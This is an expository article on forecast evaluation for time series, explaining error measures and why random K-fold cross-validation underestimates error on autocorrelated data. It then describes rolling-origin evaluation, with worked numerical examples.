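# Rolling-origin and blocked cross-validation for time-series forecasting

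## What does a test on past data try to measure?

A time series is a list of measurements of one quantity in time order, such as daily electricity demand or monthly sales. A forecasting method takes the values up to some moment and estimates later ones. Nobody can check a forecast of next month until next month arrives, so analysts usually test a method on past data. They hide part of a series, fit the method to the rest, forecast the hidden part and measure how far off the forecasts were.

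The analyst has to decide which part of the past data to hide, and different choices can give different accuracies for the same method on the same series. *Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Models*, an empirical comparison of the options, reports no consensus on the right choice. Much of the debate involves papers co-written by the forecasting researcher Christoph Bergmeir. In *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, Bergmeir and Benítez (2012) recommended hiding one unbroken stretch after another. In 2018, Bergmeir and other co-authors defended hiding points at random for one class of models. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, advised forecasting repeatedly from successive dates unless the series is short. Knowing what such a test is supposed to measure helps explain why these three recommendations differ.

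### A small series and some vocabulary

Bergmeir and Benítez illustrate their paper with a series that contains these thirteen values:

14, 10, 26, 11, −13, −15, −8, 35, 40, −8, −16, 7, 17

The symbol yₜ denotes the value at time t, so y₁ = 14 and y₁₃ = 17. If a forecaster knows every value up to y₁₀ = −8 and wants to forecast the last three, time 10 is the *forecast origin*, the last time point whose value the forecaster knows. The *horizon*, h, is the number of steps past the origin, so y₁₁ is at h = 1 and y₁₃ is at h = 3. The *context length*, p, is the number of past values the model uses to make one forecast. With p = 4, a model at origin 10 uses only −8, 35, 40 and −8. (Context length is also called the lag order or the look-back window, and "lag 1" means the value one step back.) Context length is separate from the amount of training data. A model may learn its coefficients from ten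 thousand values and still use only four for each forecast.

*Autocorrelation* is correlation between values of one series at different times. In the example, the low values −13, −15 and −8 occur together, and so do 35 and 40. The usual way to estimate autocorrelation between neighbouring values is to multiply each value's deviation from the mean by the next value's, add up the products and divide by the sum of the squared deviations. The result here is about 0.28, though thirteen values are far too few for a reliable estimate. When a series is autocorrelated, a value gives the forecaster some information about its neighbours. A model that uses only past values relies on this kind of dependence. Because of it, information about a test value can also leak into the training data when the two are close together in time.

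A series is *stationary* if, for every n, any n consecutive values have the same joint distribution wherever in the series they start. Every value therefore has the same distribution (so the same mean and variance, where these exist), and the correlation between two values depends only on how far apart they are. A series with a rising trend is not stationary, nor is one whose mean changes with the seasons. Stationary values can still be strongly autocorrelated, and they usually are in the cases that matter here. Bergmeir and Benítez observe that using a fixed set of lags as inputs already presumes something like stationarity, since the choice would make little sense if the relation between those lags and the next value kept changing.

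### From a series to a table

Standard regression methods, from linear regression to neural networks, learn from a table in which each row holds some inputs and one target. *Embedding* turns a series into such a table. Suppose a series begins 14, 10, 26, 11, −13, −15. With four lags, the first row has 14, 10, 26 and 11 as inputs and −13 as the target. The second row starts one step later, with 10, 26, 11 and −13 as inputs and −15 as the target, and the rows continue this way to the end of the series.

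| Row | Lag 4 | Lag 3 | Lag 2 | Lag 1 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 26 | 11 | −13 |
| 2 | 10 | 26 | 11 | −13 | −15 |
| 3 | 26 | 11 | −13 | −15 | −8 |
| 4 | 11 | −13 | −15 | −8 | 35 |
| 5 | −13 | −15 | −8 | 35 | 40 |
| 6 | −15 | −8 | 35 | 40 | −8 |
| 7 | −8 | 35 | 40 | −8 | −16 |
| 8 | 35 | 40 | −8 | −16 | 7 |
| 9 | 40 | −8 | −16 | 7 | 17 |

A series of n values gives n − p rows, here 13 − 4 = 9. Each row is a *window*, which consists of a context of p values and the target that follows it. Forecasting further ahead requires more target columns or a model that takes its own forecasts as inputs. A model fitted to this table is an *autoregression*, a regression of the series on its own past.

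In the table, the value −13 is the target in row 1 and then an input in rows 2 to 5, moving one column to the left each time. Every value from y₅ to y₉ likewise appears once as a target and then four times as an input. Neighbouring rows share four of their five values. An ordinary regression routine treats the nine rows as separate cases, but Bergmeir and Benítez stress that the rows are not statistically independent.

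### The error worth knowing

Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, held that analysts should ideally evaluate a method in the situations where they will use it. For a forecaster with one series and one fitted model, that points to a definite quantity: the expected error, on future values, of the model fitted to the data at hand. If D stands for the data and L for whatever penalty the forecaster puts on a miss, the quantity is

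Err(D) = E[ L(future value, forecast of the model fitted to D) | D ].

A similar quantity is the average of Err(D) over all data sets of the same size that the same process could have produced, which measures the error of the fitting procedure rather than of one fitted model. Someone about to deploy a model cares about Err(D), while a researcher comparing two algorithms may care more about the average.

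Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that in one standard case a test on held-out data does not estimate the true error of the model in hand. They took independent rows, a true linear relation with normally distributed noise, and a model fitted by least squares. Once the inputs are fixed, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the model's true error, because the true error depends on the data only through the fitted coefficients, the estimate depends only on the residuals, and in this setting coefficients and residuals are independent. So if a sample happens to produce unusually poor coefficients, the estimate does not reflect it. The same is true of a single split into training and test data. Both are better read as estimates of the average error over data sets.

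Then there is the choice of penalty. Write eₜ = yₜ − ŷₜ for the error of the forecast ŷₜ. Two measures are standard for a set of n forecasts:

- mean absolute error (MAE) = (1/n) Σ |eₜ|
- root mean squared error (RMSE) = √( (1/n) Σ eₜ² )

RMSE weights large errors more heavily than MAE does. Forecasting the mean of the possible future values minimises expected squared error, while forecasting the median minimises expected absolute error. Both measures are in the units of the series, so they are unsuitable for comparing series of different size. An MAE of 10 is presumably good for a series that averages 1,000 and poor for one that averages 1.

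In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler (2006) proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the MAE of the forecasts by the average absolute one-step error of the *naive forecast* within the training data. The naive forecast repeats the last known value at every horizon. A MASE of 2 means the forecast errors are about twice as large as the naive forecast's one-step errors in the training data.

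In the small series, the naive forecast at origin 10 is −8 for all three remaining values, which are −16, 7 and 17. The errors are −8, 15 and 25, so the MAE is 16 and the RMSE about 17.5. The average absolute step between consecutive values in the first ten is 18.2, so the MASE is 16/18.2, or about 0.88. The naive forecast scores below 1, even though the benchmark is also a naive forecast, because the denominator comes from an earlier stretch of the series with larger steps. The opposite distortion is more common with long horizons. Hewamalage and colleagues note in the preprint of their paper that forecasts far ahead often score well above 1 simply because the benchmark forecasts only one step ahead, which is easier.

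Even so, the naive forecast is worth including in any comparison. Hewamalage and colleagues tested it on a data set of daily exchange rates that many machine-learning papers use as a benchmark. Its MAE was 0.192 for forecasts 96 days ahead, against 0.279 for their own run of Autoformer, a neural network whose developers had not compared it with the naive forecast. At 720 days, the MAEs were 0.694 for the naive forecast and 0.963 for Autoformer.

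### Random folds and the last block

*Random K-fold cross-validation* is the usual way to estimate error when rows are independent. If the rows of the nine-row table were independent, we could set K = 3 and split them at random into three sets of three. We would fit the model to two sets, forecast the targets in the third and record the errors. We would repeat this until each set had been the test set once, then average the nine errors. Each row's target would be forecast once, by a model fitted without that row.

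When rows are independent and come from one distribution, a model's expected error on a held-out row equals its expected error on a new one, because the model has seen nothing connected with either. Cross-validation still tends to overstate the final model's error slightly. Each model it tests trains on fewer rows than the final model will, and accuracy generally improves with more data, as the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains. A simulation in *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) repeatedly split 90 independent observations into 80 for training and 10 for testing. The estimated mean absolute error averaged 0.859, while the true error of models trained on all 90 averaged 0.851. That gap is negligible compared with how much the estimate varied from one data set to another.

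Analysts can easily be overconfident about a cross-validation result, even when the rows are independent. Cross-validation uses every row for both training and testing, so the errors from different folds are correlated, which the usual confidence interval formula ignores. In an example by Bates and colleagues, with 90 observations and 1,000 input variables, intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

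The rows of an embedded series are not independent, and traditional forecasters have mostly avoided this problem by testing on the end of the series. In *last-block evaluation*, or *holdout*, the analyst fits the model to the early part and tests it once on the final part. This matches real use, but the test is small. A single origin gives one forecast per series at each horizon, and the score may reflect whatever happened in that stretch. In the example, the naive forecast from origin 10 had an MAE of 16. From origin 7, the forecast is again −8, but the next three values are 35, 40 and −8, so the MAE is 30.3. One remedy is to forecast from many origins in turn. Another is cross-validation, which tests on the whole series but requires a way to deal with the dependence between rows.

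### Stating an error and picking a model

Analysts use these scores to estimate how large future errors will be (*error estimation*) and to choose the best of several models (*model selection*). More accurate estimates don't always lead to a better choice. Suppose two models have true errors of 10 and 12. An analyst using a scheme that gives 7 and 9 would choose the better model, even though both estimates are off by 3. A scheme that gives 11.1 and 10.9 is off by only 1.1 on each but would lead the analyst to choose the worse model. Most comparisons of schemes for time series have focused on error estimation; *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) is unusual in concentrating on model selection.

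*Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection* (Wager, 2019) shows that cross-validation can be much better at comparing two methods than at estimating the error of either. Wager simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,600 independent rows and fitted two methods built from decision trees, a regression forest and gradient boosting, to each. The forest was noticeably more accurate, but the two methods' cross-validation scores had almost the same distribution across datasets, so it was hard to tell from a single score which method had produced it. Comparing the two scores within each dataset consistently identified the forest as the more accurate method.

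The explanation is that most of the noise in a score has nothing to do with the model. With squared errors, a cross-validation score splits into three parts:

1. The average squared noise in the targets, which even a perfect model could not predict. Its random variation is of order n^(−1/2), and it is identical for every model tested on the same rows.
2. The model's own excess error. Wager considers flexible models for which this is of order n^(−2γ), with γ between 1/4 and 1/2.
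3. A cross-term between the two, of order n^(−1/2−γ).

If n = 1,000,000 and γ = 1/3, then, ignoring constants, the shared noise is about 0.001, the excess error 0.0001 and the cross-term 0.00001. In a single score, the noise is about ten times as large as the excess error. Subtracting one score from another cancels the shared noise, and the excess errors are then about ten times as large as the remaining cross-terms.

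This doesn't always work as well. If γ reaches 1/2, as it does for simple models with a fixed number of coefficients, the excess error and the cross-term shrink at the same rate. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) concludes that standard cross-validation then struggles to tell the best such model from a slightly too large one, and that the chance of a wrong pick does not vanish as the data grow. For example, a forecaster might have to choose between autoregressions with four and five lags when four are enough. The cancellation also requires the models to share the same distortion. A scheme that understates the error of flexible models more than that of rigid ones can rank them wrongly however much data there is.

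Choosing the model with the lowest estimated error also biases that estimate downward. If twenty equally good models have noisy error estimates, the lowest will probably be below the true error, and that is the one the analyst reports. *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error* (2018) treats this bias as a problem even when each separate estimate is unbiased, and *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) attributes it to using the same data to choose the model and to test it. The direct remedy is to test the chosen model on data not used to choose it. Nested cross-validation does this by repeating the whole selection inside each training set, but this leaves less data for every fit, which hurts most when the series is short.

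## Why does random splitting mislead when neighbouring values are correlated?

Random K-fold cross-validation tends to underestimate forecast error on a time series, whose rows are not independent. This can happen in four ways, and fixing one may not fix the others. The training data may include values on both sides of a test point, although a forecaster would not have the later ones. The noise in the training rows may be correlated with the noise in the test row. The process behind the series may change, so that error measured across the whole past poorly predicts future error. Finally, the analyst may have smoothed, rescaled or decomposed the whole series before splitting it.

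### Values on both sides of the test point

Suppose each value of a series is 0.9 times the previous value plus fresh noise:

yₜ = 0.9 yₜ₋₁ + εₜ

This is a *first-order autoregression* with coefficient 0.9. If the series has mean 0 and variance 1, the noise must have variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The best forecast from yₜ₋₁ is 0.9yₜ₋₁, and its mean squared error is the noise variance, 0.19.

If one value in the middle of the series, yₜ, is hidden and estimated from all the others, the next value, yₜ₊₁, is informative too, because it equals 0.9yₜ plus noise. *Kernel Regression Estimation with Time Series Errors* (Hart, 1991) gives the best estimate for this case, which uses only the two neighbours and weights each by ρ/(1 + ρ²), where ρ is the coefficient. Here the weight is 0.9/1.81, or about 0.497, so the best estimate is almost exactly the average of the two neighbours. Its mean squared error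 is 0.19/1.81, or about 0.105.

With normally distributed noise, each neighbour adds to the precision of the estimate (one divided by its error variance). The previous value adds 1/0.19 and the next value adds 0.81/0.19. The total is 1.81/0.19, which is where the 1.81 comes from.

A test that lets a model interpolate in this way therefore reports an error of 0.105 when the real one-step forecasting error is 0.19, which is about 45% too low. In general the understatement at one step is ρ²/(1 + ρ²). It is 20% for a coefficient of 0.5 and can never exceed half. Longer horizons make it much worse, because the forecasting error grows with distance while a hidden value still has a neighbour on each side:

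| Horizon | Forecasting error | Error when interpolating | Understatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.105 | 45% |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.105 | 69% |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.105 | 84% |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 88% |

These figures assume that both neighbours are in the training set. With ten random folds, each neighbour of a test value has roughly a 10% chance of being in the test set too. This makes random splitting only slightly less misleading, because the average error of the best interpolation in a long series rises from 0.105 to about 0.113.

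Only some models can take advantage of having training values on either side of a test point. These include a curve fitted against time and any method that estimates missing values from those around them. One standard objection to random splitting, listed by Hewamalage and colleagues, is that it turns forecasting into filling in missing values. They add that some forecasting methods can't handle the gaps at all. The usual software for exponential smoothing, for example, processes a series in order and needs every value.

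A model fitted to an embedded table receives only past values as inputs, so it can't interpolate directly, but a very flexible one may come close. If the series moves slowly, the rows just before and after a test row have nearly the same inputs as it does, and their targets are the test value's two neighbours. A nearest-neighbour model, which averages the targets of the most similar training rows, could then average those two values without receiving a date.

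### Noise that training and test rows share

A score can also be too low because the fitted model has absorbed some of the test row's noise. Write each target as yᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ, where μᵢ is the part that an ideal model would predict and εᵢ is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Let m̂ᵢ be the prediction for row i from a model fitted to all the other rows. (Testing one row at a time like this is *leave-one-out* cross-validation, the extreme case of K-fold in which K equals the number of rows.) The squared error is

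(yᵢ − m̂ᵢ)² = εᵢ² + (μᵢ − m̂ᵢ)² + 2μᵢεᵢ − 2m̂ᵢεᵢ

If the noise is uncorrelated with the ideal prediction, the term 2μᵢεᵢ averages out to zero, and the expected score for the row is

E(yᵢ − m̂ᵢ)² = σ² + E(μᵢ − m̂ᵢ)² − 2E(m̂ᵢεᵢ)

De Brabanter, De Brabanter and colleagues (2011), in *Kernel Regression in the Presence of Correlated Errors*, prove a version of this result for curve fitting, and Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, uses it for regression in general. As in Wager's decomposition, the noise term is the same for every model, and the analyst wants to compare the middle term, the model's *estimation error*. The last term is unwanted. It is zero when the rows are independent, because a model fitted without row i then has no connection with that row's noise.

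When the noise is positively correlated over time, m̂ᵢ and εᵢ tend to move together. If a test value lies above its ideal prediction, its neighbours probably lie above theirs too, so a model fitted to them predicts too high and agrees with the test value because of the correlated noise. The product m̂ᵢεᵢ is then positive on average, and subtracting twice its mean makes the score too low. Negative correlation has the opposite effect and makes the score too high.

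A small calculation shows how much this can matter for a series that varies around a constant level, with noise that has variance 1 and follows a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.5. One model predicts each value as the average of the values just before and after it. Another predicts every value as the average of the whole series, which we assume is long enough to make the estimation error negligible.

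| | Two neighbours | Whole series |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 1 | 1 |
| Estimation error | 0.625 | about 0 |
| Minus twice the product | −1 | about 0 |
| Cross-validation score | 0.625 | about 1 |
| Error on a distant future value | 1.625 | about 1 |

In cross-validation, the average of two neighbours predicts better by a wide margin. But for a value far in the future, whose noise is unrelated to anything in the data, an average of two neighbouring values predicts worse by an even wider margin.

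This example also uses values on both sides of the hidden one, and in practice the two problems often occur together, but they are different. Interpolation improves the estimate of the hidden value by using information that a forecaster won't have. Shared noise can distort a score even if every prediction uses only past values as inputs, because the noise can affect the prediction through the fitted coefficients.

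### Evidence from curve smoothing

Statisticians worked out the consequences of shared noise around 1990, while studying how to fit a smooth curve to noisy data. A common method, *kernel regression*, estimates the curve at each point by a weighted average of nearby observations. The *bandwidth* sets how wide a range of observations the average covers. A narrow bandwidth gives a rough curve that passes close to every observation, and a wide one gives a smooth curve that may miss real bends. Cross-validation is a standard way to choose the bandwidth, and it works reasonably well when the errors are independent.

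N. S. Altman's *Kernel smoothing of data with correlated errors* (1990) was one of the early papers on how cross-validation fails when errors are correlated. The following year, Hart proved that when errors are positively correlated strongly enough, cross-validation almost always picks a bandwidth so narrow, as the data grow, that the curve nearly passes through every point. For small bandwidths h and n observations, the expected cross-validation score is roughly σ² + c/(nh). Strong enough correlation makes c negative, so the score keeps falling as the bandwidth shrinks.

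The correlation doesn't have to be very strong. With one widely used weighting scheme and errors that follow a first-order autoregression, the threshold is a correlation of 0.164 between neighbouring errors. Hart also shows that a correlation of 0.25 between neighbouring errors is enough even if errors further apart are uncorrelated.

In a simulation, Hart added autocorrelated noise to a known curve and compared the ideal bandwidth with the one chosen by a related criterion, which also assumes uncorrelated errors. These are the averages over 100 simulated data sets of 300 observations each, at the higher of two noise levels:

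| Correlation between neighbouring errors | Ideal bandwidth | Chosen bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0995 | 0.0955 |
| 0.35 | 0.1158 | 0.0101 |
| 0.70 | 0.1405 | 0.0083 |

With independent errors, the criterion chose nearly the ideal bandwidth. At a correlation of 0.70, it chose the same bandwidth in all 100 data sets, about one-seventeenth of the ideal and reaching only two observations on each side. More data made the choice worse. At a correlation of 0.35, the chosen bandwidth fell from about a quarter of the ideal with 100 observations to less than a tenth with 300.

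The ideal bandwidth instead grows, because correlated observations carry less separate information and the curve needs to average over more of them. De Brabanter and colleagues show that in large samples it should grow by a factor equal to the fifth root of one plus twice the sum of the error autocorrelations. This factor is about 1.41 for a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.70, and the ideal bandwidths in Hart's table grow by the same factor.

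De Brabanter and colleagues also tested leave-one-out cross-validation. They generated four sets of 200 observations of a smooth curve from the same random numbers, increasing the autocorrelation each time. As the correlation between neighbouring errors rose from 0 to 0.14, 0.37 and 0.61, the chosen bandwidth fell from 0.09 to 0.034, 0.0084 and 0.0072. A corrected procedure that also leaves out each test point's neighbours gave bandwidths between 0.09 and 0.13 throughout. The failure is easy to understand from a plot of such data, because a run of positive errors looks just like a bump in the curve.

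Other methods also fail when neighbouring values are correlated. *Nonparametric Regression with Correlated Errors* (Opsomer, Wang and Yang, 2001) reviews how several popular ways of choosing how much to smooth fail with kernel methods, splines and wavelets.

Hart's example with real data is an annual index of European wheat prices from 1500 to 1869. Two methods that allow for autocorrelation chose bandwidths of 37 and 24 years, and the resulting curves show the slow movement of prices over the centuries. The method that assumes uncorrelated errors chose 2.1 years, and its curve follows nearly every fluctuation. This rough curve describes the long-term trend poorly, though Hart points out that it would be useful for estimating missing values in the series.

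### A process that changes over time

Cross-validation also assumes that the test rows come from the same distribution as future data. Bergmeir and Benítez treat the failure of this assumption as a separate theoretical objection, because a process that changes over time breaks it whether or not neighbouring values are correlated.

A monthly series might vary around 100 for 80 months and then around 120 for the latest 20, with independent noise of variance 1 throughout. A crude model forecasts the average of its training data. Under random splitting, every training set mixes the two periods and averages about 104. Before noise is added, the squared error is about 16 for the 80% of test values near 100 and about 256 for the 20% near 120. The mean squared error is therefore about 65 including noise, but if the level stays at 120, it will be about 257 on future values.

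Testing on the last 20 months would also give the wrong answer. The model would train only on the earlier period, forecast 100 and score about 401, which is too pessimistic because the final model's training data will include at least some months at the new level. However, the poor score would alert the analyst that something had changed.

When a series changes over time, a random split can also make the error look too high. If the series has become calmer, a test that includes the turbulent years overstates future errors. Hewamalage and colleagues note that the error could also come out too high in daily data with a weekly pattern if all the Sundays happened to land in the test set, leaving the model none to learn from. They also stress that no way of splitting past data can reveal a break that has not happened yet. If the level jumps next month, forecasting from successive past dates will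 underestimate the error as well.

One suggestion for handling predictable changes, such as a steady trend or a fixed seasonal pattern, is to remove the pattern, forecast it separately and cross-validate what remains. This can work if the remainder is stationary. But an analyst who estimates the trend from the whole series before splitting the remainder has already used the test data.

### Preprocessing before the split

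The clearest case is smoothing with a centred three-point moving average, which replaces each value with the mean of itself and its two neighbours. In the small series from the previous section, y₉ = 40, y₁₀ = −8 and y₁₁ = −16, so the smoothed value at time 10 is 16/3, or about 5.3. A forecaster at origin 10 could not have calculated this value, because it includes y₁₁. A model that receives it along with the raw values 40 and −8 can recover the target y₁₁ exactly, as 3 × 16/3 − 40 + 8 = −16, and would have zero test error.

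A strictly chronological test avoids the mistake of random splitting, but no way of dividing the rows removes a future value that is already in the inputs. Hart notes that smoothing independent observations with a moving average also gives the results correlated errors. With a three-point average, the correlation between neighbours is 2/3.

Forecasters often make a similar mistake with *decomposition*, which separates a series into components, such as a slow trend and faster cycles, so that a model can forecast each one. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) cites fifteen papers that decomposed a whole data set before dividing the components into training and test parts. With common decomposition methods, adding one value to the end of a series changes the components for earlier dates, so components calculated from the full series differ from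 those a forecaster would have had at the time. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) states as a lemma that when one such method, the empirical wavelet transform, is applied to the full series, the components at a test month contain information from later months, which makes the reported accuracy optimistic.

The remedy is to repeat the preprocessing at each forecast origin, using only the data up to that point. The tourism paper decomposes the series again at each origin and uses only the training data to rescale it and to choose the model and its settings. *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021) describes a variant that needs less computation because it decomposes only the values inside the model's context.

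Rescaling a series by its overall mean and standard deviation usually leaks less, since it passes on only two numbers. In the small series, including the last three values moves the mean from 9.2 to 7.7. But if a series has a strong trend, the overall mean reveals something about how far it will rise. Hewamalage and colleagues say that analysts should calculate summary features, too, from the training data only. They also warn about models trained on many series at once. If one series runs to a later date than another, it may already contain the effects of a shock, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, that the model is supposed to forecast in the other. A model pretrained on a large collection of public data can have the same problem.

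Cutting a series into windows before splitting it can cause a leak, because a window that straddles the boundary puts test values into a training row. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, compared this with splitting first and building windows inside each part, using an LSTM (a neural network for sequences) on 1,462 daily temperatures. With ten folds and a context length of ten, building the windows first lowered the RMSE by 3.7% at one step ahead, 19.3% at two steps and 20.5% at three. With single chronological splits, the difference was mostly below 5%.

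The direction of this result is plausible, but the exact sizes are doubtful. The study covers one series and one network. At two steps ahead, the RMSE of the leak-free runs had a standard deviation of 0.47, against 0.01 for the leaky runs. The leaky RMSE also fell from 1.86 at one step to 1.68 at two, although forecasting further ahead should be harder. The study also did not test random splitting, since each of the ten folds was a run of consecutive days. Assigning rows to folds at random would leave far more training windows overlapping a test window.

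### Correlated observations and correlated errors

Cross-validation can work on correlated data, and Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, call it a common mistake to assume otherwise. They show that the score is unbiased, apart from the effect of slightly smaller training sets, if the training rows are statistically related to the test row in the same way as the full data are to the value the model will eventually predict. Suppose house prices within a city share a common component. Random cross-validation is suitable for predicting more prices in the same cities, because the training data will be as informative about those prices as about the test rows, but it is too optimistic for predicting prices in new cities.

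For squared error, the amount by which the score understates the true error is

2 × (average covariance of prediction and target in the test − covariance of prediction and target in real use)

In the example with two neighbours, the covariance is 0.5 in the test and 0 for a distant future value, so the test understates the error by 1, giving 0.625 instead of 1.625. Yuval and Rosset (2025) show in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* that the condition for an unbiased score holds for any measure of error and any type of model.

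In forecasting, the effect of random splitting depends heavily on how much correlation the model leaves in its errors. In the first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.9, neighbouring observations have a correlation of 0.9. If a model forecasts every value as the overall mean, its errors are the deviations from the mean, which also have a correlation of 0.9. If it forecasts each value as 0.9 times the previous one, its errors are the noise terms εₜ, which are uncorrelated.

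A model can also remove only part of the correlation. Suppose the true process is yₜ = 0.5yₜ₋₁ + 0.3yₜ₋₂ + εₜ and the analyst fits an autoregression with a single lag. The correlation between neighbouring observations is about 0.71, and the correlation between neighbouring model errors is still about −0.21.

The curve-smoothing studies fit a curve against time, with no lagged values among the inputs, so all the short-term correlation ends up in the errors. An autoregression with enough lags has uncorrelated errors, and its inputs are only past values, wherever the test row falls in the series. The 2018 defence of random folds by Bergmeir and co-authors relies on this difference, but Lusompa argues that uncorrelated errors are not enough to remove the bias in a finite sample.

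## How does rolling-origin evaluation work?

In a rolling-origin evaluation, the analyst chooses a series of past dates. At each date, they fit the model to the data so far, forecast the next few values and compare the forecasts with what happened. Each time, all the training values come before the test values, so the model cannot interpolate. Correlated noise is also less of a problem, because any correlation between the last training errors and the first test errors will also exist between the newest data and the errors of the next real forecast. If the process generating the data stays the same, the test therefore meets Rabinowicz and Rosset's condition for an unbiased score, apart from the effect of smaller training sets.

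### The procedure

1. Choose the first forecast origin, the longest horizon H and the *stride*, which is the number of time steps between one origin and the next.
2. Fit the model to the values up to the origin.
3. Forecast the next H values.
4. Record the error at each horizon from 1 to H.
5. Move the origin forward by the stride.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until fewer than H values remain after the origin.
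7. Average the errors separately for each horizon.

Call the m origins o₁ to oₘ, and write ŷ(t | o) for the forecast of y(t) from origin o. The mean absolute error at horizon h is then

MAE(h) = (1/m) Σⱼ |y(oⱼ + h) − ŷ(oⱼ + h | oⱼ)|

The naive forecast needs no fitting, so the thirteen-value series from the first section is enough for an example. With a first origin of 7, H = 3 and a stride of 1, there are four origins. These are the absolute errors:

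| Origin | Last known value | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −8 | 43 | 48 | 0 |
| 8 | 35 | 5 | 43 | 51 |
| 9 | 40 | 48 | 56 | 33 |
| 10 | −8 | 8 | 15 | 25 |
| Average | | 26 | 40.5 | 27.25 |

The last-block test in the first section used only the row for origin 10. Four origins are still very few, and it is probably due to chance that the average is lower at three steps than at two.

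A more realistic case is ten years of monthly data (120 values) with forecasts up to 12 months ahead. If the first origin is month 60, the last is month 108, because 12 values must remain to check the forecasts. A stride of 1 gives 49 origins and 49 × 12 = 588 errors, while a stride of 12 gives 5 origins (months 60, 72, 84, 96 and 108) and 60 errors.

The 588 errors from a stride of 1 contain less information than 588 independent errors would, because they cover only 60 values, the same ones that a stride of 12 tests. With a stride of 1, the analyst forecasts every value from y₇₂ to y₁₀₉ twelve times, so one unusual month affects twelve errors. With a stride of 12, the analyst forecasts each value once, but each horizon always falls in the same calendar month. If the series starts in January, every origin is a December, and all five one-step forecasts are for January. The analyst can't tell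 whether a large error at six steps comes from the horizon or from something peculiar to June. A stride of 5 is a reasonable compromise here, with 10 origins in 10 different calendar months.

In some software, the user specifies the number of origins to skip, which is one less than the stride. The software tutorial *Expanding window approach* uses an initial training window of 120 months, a horizon of 18 and a skip of 17, so the stride equals the horizon and the test periods follow one another without overlapping.

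An analyst with little data can also continue past origin 108 with shorter and shorter forecasts. In the monthly example, this adds 66 errors, but the averages at different horizons then cover slightly different periods, with 60 errors at one step and 49 at twelve.

Bergmeir and Benítez warn that combining all the horizons into one number can mislead, because which method does best often depends on the horizon. In an example from Hewamalage and colleagues, trend and season may matter most for a forecast 400 steps ahead, while the latest few values may dominate a forecast one step ahead.

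The origin also has to match the time when the data become available. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a one-day-ahead model that uses summary statistics for the whole current day, so it can't be run before midnight. If the people who need the forecast work from nine to five, they will first see it on the day it is meant to predict, and the test will have scored a forecast they could not have had in time.

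### Tashman's three choices

*Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (Tashman, 2000) supplied much of the vocabulary for these tests. Tashman observed that researchers had paid attention to which series and error measures to use but had not formally analysed how to run the test itself, which made studies hard to replicate and compare. For a single series, Tashman advised rolling the origin, recalibrating the model and using several test periods.

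#### Fixed or rolling origin

With a *fixed origin*, the analyst makes one set of forecasts from one date, as in last-block evaluation. Svetunkov (2025) notes in *Rolling Origin* that an outlier or a level shift may let a poor model beat a more appropriate one in this setup. Forecasting competitions still use a fixed origin because the organisers can keep the test values secret, and they compensate by using many series. Tashman recommended choosing these series in precisely described groups, with similar series within each group and clear differences between groups.

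A rolling origin gives several forecasts at every horizon, but it makes data leakage harder to rule out than a fixed origin does. Test values should join the training data as the origin moves forward, but a programming mistake can add them too early. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that outsiders can hardly check for such mistakes and often have to trust the software.

They also warn against judging rolling forecasts from a plot. One-step naive forecasts repeat the series one step late, so they look accurate because the horizontal distance between the two lines is small. The forecast error is the vertical distance, which may be large.

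#### Recalibrating or updating

When the origin moves, the analyst can refit the model (*recalibrating*) or keep the fitted model and only give it the new values as inputs (*updating*). Suppose a first-order autoregression fitted to the first 60 months has a coefficient of 0.9. If the analyst updates the model at origin 61, the coefficient stays at 0.9 and the forecast for month 62 is 0.9y₆₁. If the analyst recalibrates, the coefficient is estimated again from all 61 values. If the new estimate is 0.89, the forecast is 0.89y₆₁.

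Updating tests one fitted model as it ages. Recalibrating averages the errors of 49 models, so it measures the performance of the fitting procedure more than that of any one model.

Tashman expected recalibration to give better forecasts. Bergmeir and Benítez reply that updating is probably closer to normal practice, in which experts build a model once and later only feed it new data. The test should match what the forecaster will do in use, which depends mostly on how much computation a fit takes. Exponential smoothing and ARIMA, a family of linear models that combines autoregression with differencing, are quick to refit, and the usual software refits them at every origin. Hewamalage and colleagues contrast exponential smoothing on a monthly series with gradient boosting on a five-minute series, where refitting at every origin is not feasible. Users of large learned models therefore usually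 feed them new values as inputs and retrain them only occasionally, often after signs that the process has changed.

Updating is easy for a model that reads a fixed number of past values. A recurrent neural network also carries an internal state from step to step, so the analyst has to run it through the whole series again to rebuild that state, even if its weights stay the same.

The stride and the refitting schedule can differ. In the monthly example, an analyst could forecast from all 49 origins but refit the model only at origins 60, 72, 84, 96 and 108. This gives 588 errors from five fits, and it is a realistic test if the model will be retrained once a year.

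#### Expanding or sliding training set

An analyst who recalibrates also has to decide whether to keep the old data. An *expanding* training set grows with each origin, from y₁–y₆₀ to y₁–y₁₀₈ in the example. A *sliding* set, which much of the literature calls a "rolling window", keeps its length and drops the oldest values, so a 60-month set ends as y₄₉–y₁₀₈. The `tsCV` function described in R Documentation's *Time series cross-validation* uses an expanding set unless the user sets a length for a sliding one.

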